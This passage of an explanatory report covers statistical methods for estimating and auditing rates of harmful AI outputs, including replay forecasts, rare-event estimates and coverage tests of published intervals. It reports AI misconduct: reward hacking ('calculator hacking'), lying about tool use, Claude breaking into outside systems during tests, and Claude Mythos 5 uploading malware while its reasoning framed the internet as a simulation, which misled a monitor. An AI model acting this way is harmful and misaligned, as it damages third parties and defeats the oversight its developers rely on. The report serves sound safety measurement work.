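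To locate the errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release. They had GPT-5.4 respond to openings from its own real conversations, which separates two ratios:

forecast / outcome = (replay of old openings / replay of new openings) × (replay of new openings / outcome)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed traffic, since only the openings differ. The second measures how well the replay imitates real use, since the model and the kind of opening are the same. The two can partly cancel each other out.

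Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic can therefore account for a factor of at most about 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the environment for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated the replayed responses with different software from that used to serve users, and says it has since fixed this.

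But changes in traffic also matter. The GPT-5.2 openings were at least 40 days older than the GPT-5.4 conversations used to check the forecasts. For a typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may have come from updates to the models' standing instructions, but it still suggests that developers should use the most recent openings available.

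Replay is hardest when a model uses tools, because a file or website may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' replies. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, this simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Another model compared real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

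### How wide the intervals needed to be

Williams and colleagues show error bars of one standard error, which reflect only sampling error, and report no 95% intervals or coverage. Their earlier forecasts can provide a rough interval that also accounts for other errors. They list 18 forecasts, covering nine categories of disallowed content for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the largest error was a factor of 4.0. If each GPT-5.4 interval had run from a quarter of the forecast to four times the forecast, the intervals would have contained 19 of the 20 outcomes, all except calculator hacking.

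Intervals that wide would have been little help in judging whether the new model was better or worse. They also contain the old GPT-5.2 rate in 19 of 20 categories. The exception is again calculator hacking, where the whole interval is below the old rate even though the true rate tripled.

The outcomes are also less certain than a full count. The rate for extremism is based on about 32 flagged responses among 700,000, so its 95% interval is roughly 3.1 to 6.5 per 100,000. Because the same judge produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, the comparison tests only whether the simulation predicts that judge's flags in this part of ChatGPT's traffic.

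Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list, and for these they did state a confidence level. A new kind that occurred in 2.86 of every 100,000 responses would appear about 20 times in 700,000, and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%. Their search of the real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds. The conclusion that no new kind was that common depends on the search always noticing a behaviour that appears ten times. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a retrospective test, in which the search would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release.

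### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Newer models wrote new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

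Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the outcome. That range resembles a 95% interval, but they calculated its width from the outcomes. It is also so wide that a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would mean anything from about 0.9 to 110.

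The forecasts were much worse for six categories that depend on tools or long tasks, including calculator hacking and lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. They also give an average factor of only 3.6 for all misalignment categories, so a few extreme ratios probably dominate the larger figure. WildChat has little material for testing these six categories. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations the user wrote at most two messages, and in 3% the only message was a greeting.

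Outside researchers also can't see the private reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer. When the judge didn't have this reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose from 3.6 to 4.0, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### Checking estimates of very rare behaviour

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such probabilities with less computation, and they check the estimates against much larger samples.

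Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They partly remove the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, which makes an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful answers far more often. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. Risk-weighted sampling from a log uses the same principle.

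Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

Researchers checked the method by comparing its estimates with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 from the original model. The estimates matched this benchmark using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. But the benchmark is itself a sample, and the researchers note that it is less reliable for very rare harm.

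They also left out requests for which the benchmark found no harmful answer, which distorts the comparison. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the benchmark finds at least one harmful answer 63% of the time, and in those cases its average estimate is 1.58 in 10,000. A perfectly accurate low-compute estimate would then look 37% too low. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, any benchmark estimate above zero is at least ten times too high. Some of the low-compute estimates are far too small for the benchmark to check, such as the estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

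Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If a share s of the tested requests exceeds some level of risk, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For example, if s is 1 in 1,000, the chance for 1,000 new requests is 63%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, the set consisted of 309 requests, each worded 25 ways, and was split at random, so nearly every request would have appeared in both parts in different wordings. This makes the test easier than predicting unfamiliar requests.

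Logit path extrapolation also compares a model with an unsafe version of itself. It blends the two models' next-word scores in different proportions, measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extends the trend to the original model. A test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, used 100,000 answers per request as the benchmark. The method was as good at identifying the requests that had produced at least one harmful answer as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many answers. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, which it could do even if its probability estimates were inaccurate.

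### Forecasting from hundreds of requests to tens of thousands

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of requests to a larger one. They calculate each request's probability p of producing a harmful answer and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of requests with a score of at least ψ, and a and b are the fitted constants. Extending the line to n = 90,000 predicts the highest probability among 90,000 requests.

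Most of their misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, such as an instruction for making chlorine gas. The researchers could calculate it exactly from the model's next-word probabilities, so it had no sampling error and did not depend on a judge who could make mistakes. But this measure misses the many other wordings in which a model can give the same dangerous information.

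Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of sample size tested, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error refer to the same forecasts, the 28% outside the tenfold range must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An interval of a factor of ten either way would therefore have had poor coverage, and its misses would often have been very large.

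The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores. For a safety forecast, overestimating is less dangerous than underestimating. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. They drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, which is a large part of why real use is hard to forecast.

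### Reviews of whole logs

We found no example of a developer or platform that published a rate from a sample and later reviewed the whole log. Anthropic has searched very large logs, but its aim was to find incidents. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases found into four categories, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. These cases show that the behaviours occur, but calculating a rate also requires the number of runs searched and a consistent rule for counting cases.

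An earlier search comes closer. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic later explained that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems in these incidents, which involved six runs. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have had a 64% chance of missing all six.

The list of runs was also incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth incident. No sample from the original list could have included it. Comparing a sample with a "full" review of the same incomplete list would not reveal the error, because both leave out the same transcripts.

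Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is weak evidence that it would catch others, because the exact 95% interval for the share it catches runs from 40% to 100% and all four came from tests built by the same outside company. A careful review of a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan excluded would have helped show how much it missed.

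The model under review can also mislead the model that reviews it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. Of the three incidents it had analysed in depth, the monitors would have caught two but missed the one that worried the company most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted that description.

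## How to run a coverage test on an AI system's logs

A developer can test its intervals the way an election authority does, but it has to settle each step before it sees a result that might lead it to change the plan. The example is again a month's log of 1,000,000 outputs, 1,000 of them harmful, with a sample of 10,000.

### Before anyone labels an output

The developer first fixes the sampling frame by listing every output in the log. It publishes the number of outputs and what it left out, and computes an integrity code from the list and the outputs' text. INE closed its list of polling stations on 25 May 2024, eight days before the vote. It later reported a total of 170,174 stations and listed the 127 it had subtracted.

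The developer next fixes the definition of harm, the judge's instructions, the interval formula and the denominator. Williams and colleagues froze their judge's instructions before making their forecasts. The denominator is easy to overlook. In 2024 Mexico's committee gave the presidential results as shares of all votes but the congressional results as shares of valid votes, while some of INE's social media messages used all votes. The committee recommended using all votes in future. A developer has to choose whether to report a rate per output, per conversation or per user.

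The developer should obtain the seed for the random draw only after that. It can ask outsiders for the numbers, as INE did, or use a public lottery result that comes out after the frame's integrity code. If the seed came first, someone could reorder the list to keep awkward outputs out of the sample. This risk is greater than in an election because the outputs already exist, while Mexico drew its stations before anyone had voted. The selection program should also be final by this point. Changes to the procedure in 2024 lengthened the Mexican draw from one hour to almost four, and the committee asked that nobody request changes to the program in the last days.

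The developer can rehearse the whole process on a test log with known labels, which can expose faults while there is still time to fix them. In INE's last rehearsal, 185 of 7,571 presidential stations (2.4%) had at least one figure that differed from the made-up votes. In the state races, the share ranged from 1% to 11%. Coverage was as expected everywhere except Jalisco, where 8% of stations had an error. Morelos had the highest share of stations with errors, 11%, but its coverage was as expected, so the share of wrong records is a poor guide to whether an interval will miss.

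### Publishing, reviewing and comparing

The developer now has the sample labelled and publishes the interval before the full review starts, because it could otherwise drop estimates that turned out badly. Mexican rules, quoted by Erdely Ruiz, require the committee to report its results whatever they are and however much of the sample has arrived. By the next day, the authority must publish the selection protocol, the formulas and the figures from every station used in the calculation, and keep them online for at least six months. A developer can't publish private conversations, but it can publish an integrity code for the file of labels and let an outside auditor inspect the file.

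Reviewers then label all 1,000,000 outputs under the same definition, without seeing the sample's labels. This full review corresponds to the district count in an election. If a model reviews the outputs, experts should relabel a random subset, including outputs the model did not flag, to correct its total.

Suppose the corrected total is 1,000, or 0.1%, but the published interval was 0.006% to 0.091%. To trace the miss, the developer looks up the sampled outputs in the full review, much as Erdely Ruiz looked up the official figures for the sampled stations:

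| | Harmful | Outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, review's labels | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.100% |
| Whole sample, review's labels | 9 | 10,000 | 0.090% |
| Sampled outputs that reached the judge, review's labels | 4 | 9,600 | 0.042% |
| The same outputs, original labels | 3 | 9,600 | 0.031% |

The drop from each row to the next measures the error from one cause. Sampling error accounts for 0.010 points, missing outputs for 0.048 and a wrong label for 0.010. The main fault is therefore the missing outputs, which in this example never reached the judge because they were too long for it. In the review, such outputs make up 4% of the log but contain 400 of its 1,000 harmful outputs.

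Correcting the one wrong label would also have raised the upper limit to 0.107%, enough for the interval to include the true value. The sizes of the drops are a better guide to the cause of the miss than whether a correction makes the interval include the true value.

This tracing requires good records. Dobi and colleagues store every sampled item with its weight, its label and the versions of the policy, prompt and model, so they can investigate a strange result with a database query. Mexico's committee similarly recommended a sample-based study of why the worksheets, the signed tally sheets and the transcribed figures differ.

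### What redraws add

One month gives only one interval per category, which is too few to measure coverage. A redraw test can measure it by repeatedly drawing new samples from the labelled log and counting how often the formula's interval contains the rate from the full count. For Clopper–Pearson intervals here, coverage is about 98%.

The developer can also use redraws to measure how much a known fault lowers coverage. If the computer leaves the long outputs out of each new sample, coverage falls to about 85%. This fault alone would therefore produce a miss about one month in seven, so the original miss was not a rare event.

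As in the State of Mexico, redraws can't reveal a fault nobody has noticed, or harm the review missed. Here they would have shown 98% coverage for as long as the judge kept losing long outputs.

### How many intervals the test needs

Only published intervals test the whole process. Suppose the developer wants a 5% risk of rejecting a method that really has 95% coverage, and an 80% chance of rejecting one whose miss rate is p₁ instead of 5%. The usual bell-shaped approximation gives the number of independent intervals as

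n = [(1.645 √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − 0.05)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

| True coverage | Intervals needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 22 |
| 85% | 44 |
| 90% | 150 |
| 93% | 820 |

For 90% coverage, p₁ is 0.10 and the formula gives (0.611/0.05)², or about 150 intervals, which is nearly three years of weekly intervals. Because misses come in whole numbers, the exact number needed is slightly higher. With 150 intervals, the developer should reject at 13 or more misses, which detects 90% coverage 75% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 170 intervals.

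Detecting the fault with long outputs by counting misses would take about 44 intervals, but tracing a single miss revealed it at once. Counting is most useful for faults that leave no obvious trace, such as a formula that makes intervals slightly too narrow. Clopper–Pearson intervals should miss only about 2% of the time on this log, so even a 5% miss rate would suggest that something is wrong.

Banks run the same kind of test on forecasts of their trading losses. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the standard version, which Kupiec published in 1995. With T₁ misses, T₀ hits, a promised miss rate p and an observed rate π = T₁/(T₀ + T₁), the statistic is

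LR = −2 ln[(1 − p)^T₀ p^T₁ / ((1 − π)^T₀ π^T₁)]

If the promise is true and the record is long, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Unlike the calculation above, this test also rejects intervals that miss too rarely, but it is unreliable for short records. None of the 44 Mexican intervals of 2024 missed, which gives an LR of 4.5. The approximation gives this result a probability of 3%, while the exact probability is 10%. With so few expected misses, a developer should use exact binomial probabilities.

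The timing of misses matters too. Five misses in 100 weeks is what we would expect from a 95% method, but five in a row suggest that it temporarily broke down. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) warns that a test of the overall miss rate can have no power to detect dependence between misses. Risk analysts therefore add a second test, described in *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024), that checks whether a miss is more likely just after another miss.

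### Why overlapping categories count for less

A developer might try to reach 150 intervals faster by tracking ten categories of harm for 15 weeks, but if all ten use the same weekly sample, their intervals tend to miss the full counts in the same weeks.

A single threat can count as harassment, hate and violence at once, so categories can overlap. Suppose each of the ten categories has 1,000 harmful outputs, and 500 of these belong to all ten. The estimates for any two categories then have a correlation of 0.5. Assuming normally distributed errors, the correlation between their intervals missing the full count is about 0.14. By the design-effect formula, the 150 intervals give as much information as 150/(1 + 9 × 0.14), or about 66, independent ones. The developer would need 34 weeks instead of 15 to get the equivalent of 150 independent intervals.

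A shared fault makes this worse. If a broken logging system spoils all ten intervals in a week, those ten count as one piece of evidence. In the extreme case, where the intervals in each week always succeed or fail together, the 150 intervals provide only as much evidence as 15 independent ones.

Overlapping periods have the same effect. Pinterest smooths its daily rates with a seven-day average. If a developer published an interval around such an average every day, each interval would share six days of data with the previous one. A year of these daily intervals would provide little more evidence about coverage than 52 separate weekly intervals.

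### Outputs that are in neither the sample nor the review

The developer can run the test only on outputs it has kept. Both the sample and the full review miss deleted chats, conversations of customers whose contracts forbid storage, and products outside the logging system. OpenAI's forecasting study, for instance, left out temporary chats. Even an interval with perfect coverage of the log's rate gives no information about outputs missing from the log.

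Deleted outputs can bias the log even when few users delete them. Suppose users delete 30% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones before the developer finalizes the sampling frame. The log then has 700 harmful outputs among 949,750, a rate of 0.074% instead of 0.1%, and the test would not detect the difference.

If the developer knows how many outputs are missing, it can at least calculate limits on the overall rate of harmful outputs. Suppose it kept 1,000,000 outputs, 0.1% of them harmful, and another 250,000 left no record. The overall rate is then between 0.08%, if none of the missing outputs was harmful, and 20.08%, if all of them were. At a more plausible rate of 1% among the missing outputs, the overall rate is 0.28%, nearly three times the rate in the log.

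A breakdown by product or region also matters, because a gap that is small overall can be concentrated in one place. The 127 polling stations that INE subtracted were less than 0.1% of the country's stations, but 109 of them were in Chiapas, where they made up 1.6% of the state's stations.

For customers who don't allow storage, the developer can narrow the limits by having a model label outputs as the system produces them and storing only the totals. If that is impossible, some customers may agree to a one-off sample. Volunteers may behave differently from the rest, so the developer should report their rate separately. In either case, the headline should name the population it covers, such as "stored consumer chats in October".

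### A score that penalises width

Coverage alone rewards vague intervals. The interval score corrects this by combining length and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u and a true value θ, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from θ to the nearest limit, if θ is outside)

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so the penalty is 40 times the distance of the miss. Lower scores are better. The factor of 40 discourages deliberately reporting intervals that are too narrow or too wide. Moving one limit inwards by a small amount shortens the interval by that amount but adds 40 times as much to the penalty whenever the true value is beyond that limit. The move therefore lowers the expected score only if the chance of a miss on that side is below 1/40, or 2.5%, which is what a 95% interval allows on each side.

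Suppose a sample from the example log contains four harmful outputs. For the whole log, the Wald interval is then 8 to 792 harmful outputs, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 109 to 1,024. The Wald interval is shorter, but it misses the true count of 1,000 by 208, so its score is 784 + 40 × 208, or 9,104. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true count, so its score is its width, 915.

One sample can mislead, so the next table gives averages over all possible samples of 10,000.

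| | Average length | Average penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1,220 | 450 | 1,670 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1,340 | 150 | 1,490 |
| Wilson | 1,280 | 220 | 1,500 |
| Jeffreys | 1,240 | 250 | 1,490 |

The Wald interval is clearly the worst, and the other three are nearly tied. Hofer and Held (2022), in *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score*, also ranked Wald last among eleven intervals, in samples of up to 100. Jeffreys came first when they gave extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. They caution that statisticians designed the interval score for predictions and that using it for confidence intervals needs more theoretical support.

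Mexico's merged intervals show how the score penalizes both width and misses. Claudia Sheinbaum's interval was 2.4 points long and contained the result, so it scored 2.4. An interval of 0.54 points, the planned precision for the stations that reported, would have had a lower, better score unless it missed by more than 0.047 points. In 2018, José Antonio Meade's interval was only 0.6 points long but missed by 0.11, so it scored 5.0.

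The score has no pass mark, so a developer needs to compare it with another method's score on the same months. The developer can also publish intervals at several confidence levels. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes a plan to score each COVID-19 forecast on eleven intervals, with stated confidence from 10% to 98%.

### Cost, privacy and a two-stage substitute

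A person labelling one output a minute would need about 16,700 hours to get through the log, or roughly nine years of full-time work. A model is far cheaper. Pinterest's instructions to its model take about 3,000 tokens per item. If the output and the answer add 600, the whole log takes 3.6 billion tokens, which would cost $3,600 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Checking the model's labels may cost more, since experts working at one output a minute would need about 140 hours for the 8,500 outputs in the audit described earlier.

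Privacy can be a harder obstacle, because an exhaustive review processes every conversation, including those a sample would have skipped. Developers can reduce this intrusion by removing names first and letting people see only the audit sample. Dobi and colleagues label content without user identities and keep the results in restricted tables with time limits. Restricting the review to users who have agreed to it protects the others but leaves even more conversations out of the frame.

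If storage limits force the developer to delete outputs before the review, a model could label each one as it arrives. The labels could stay encrypted until the developer has published its interval, much as INE encrypted its lists of stations.

When a full review is impossible, a much larger and better-designed sample can replace it. Suppose, as before, that a classifier marks 20,000 outputs as high-risk, and that these include 800 of the 1,000 harmful outputs.

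1. Run the classifier over the whole log.
2. Label all 20,000 high-risk outputs.
3. Use a new seed to draw 80,000 of the other 980,000 outputs, and label those too.
4. Have people relabel a random part of both groups.
5. Multiply the number of harmful outputs in the low-risk sample by 980,000/80,000, or 12.25, and add the number from the high-risk group.

This takes a tenth of the labels of a full review. The low-risk sample should contain about 16 harmful outputs, and the estimated total has a standard error of about 47, compared with 314 for the original sample of 10,000. (This leaves out labelling errors, which add to both.)

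The substitute has its own sampling error, so even a sound interval will miss it slightly too often. How much depends on the ratio of the two standard errors:

| Substitute's standard error, relative to the original's | Share of sound 95% intervals that contain the substitute's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.15 (as in the example) | 94.7% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 83% |

A second sample no more precise than the first would therefore make a good method look bad. With a ratio of 0.15, the distortion is too small to matter. The second sample needs a new seed because, if it reused the first one's outputs, the two estimates would share errors and agree too often.

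The substitute makes redraws less reliable. The developer would have to build an artificial log by copying each labelled low-risk output about 12 times, and the 16 or so harmful outputs among them might not resemble the harmful outputs it never found.

### When the interval straddles a safety limit

Suppose the developer has promised to keep the harmful-output rate below 0.15% and finds 10 harmful outputs in its sample of 10,000. The estimate is 0.10%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.048% to 0.184%. The developer should report all these figures and state that the sample does not show whether the system meets the limit. Reporting only that 0.10% is below 0.15% would hide the uncertainty, and reporting only that the rate "may be as high as 0.18%" would hide that the best estimate is well under the limit.

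A decision still has to follow, and the developer should publish the rule for it before drawing the sample, as IFE did for the announcement in 2006. The choice of rule determines who bears the uncertainty:

- Under a strict rule, the developer releases the system only if the whole interval is below the limit. With 10,000 labels, a system with a true rate of 0.10% would pass only 22% of the time.
- Under a lenient rule, the developer holds the system back only if the whole interval is above the limit. A system with a true rate of 0.20%, a third over the limit, would be released 79% of the time.

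The strict rule is the better default for severe harms because it gives the developer a reason to collect more labels, while the lenient rule gives them a reason to keep the sample small. With about 42,000 labels, a system with a true rate of 0.10% would have an 80% chance of passing the strict rule.

The developer may not keep adding labels until the interval clears the limit, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. If it plans two checks, one at 10,000 labels and one at 42,000, it can use 97.5% intervals at both, so that the chance that either interval misses the true value is at most 5%.

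If the developer has to decide before it can collect more labels, it can weigh the two possible mistakes. Under the Jeffreys method, 10 harmful outputs in 10,000 give a probability of about 9% that the true rate is above the 0.15% limit. If releasing a system that is over the limit is L times as bad as needlessly delaying one that is under it, the developer should delay when that probability exceeds 1/(1 + L). This cut-off is 4.8% for L = 20, so the developer should delay, but 16.7% for L = 5, so it should release. Choosing L is an ethical judgement, and publishing the value lets outsiders dispute it.

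The later full count shows whether the decision was right if the count and the limit measure the same thing. The error-prone model judge described earlier would put this log's rate at 0.19%, above the limit, although the true rate is 0.10%. A developer that sets its limit in terms of true harm has to correct the judge's count before comparing it with the limit.
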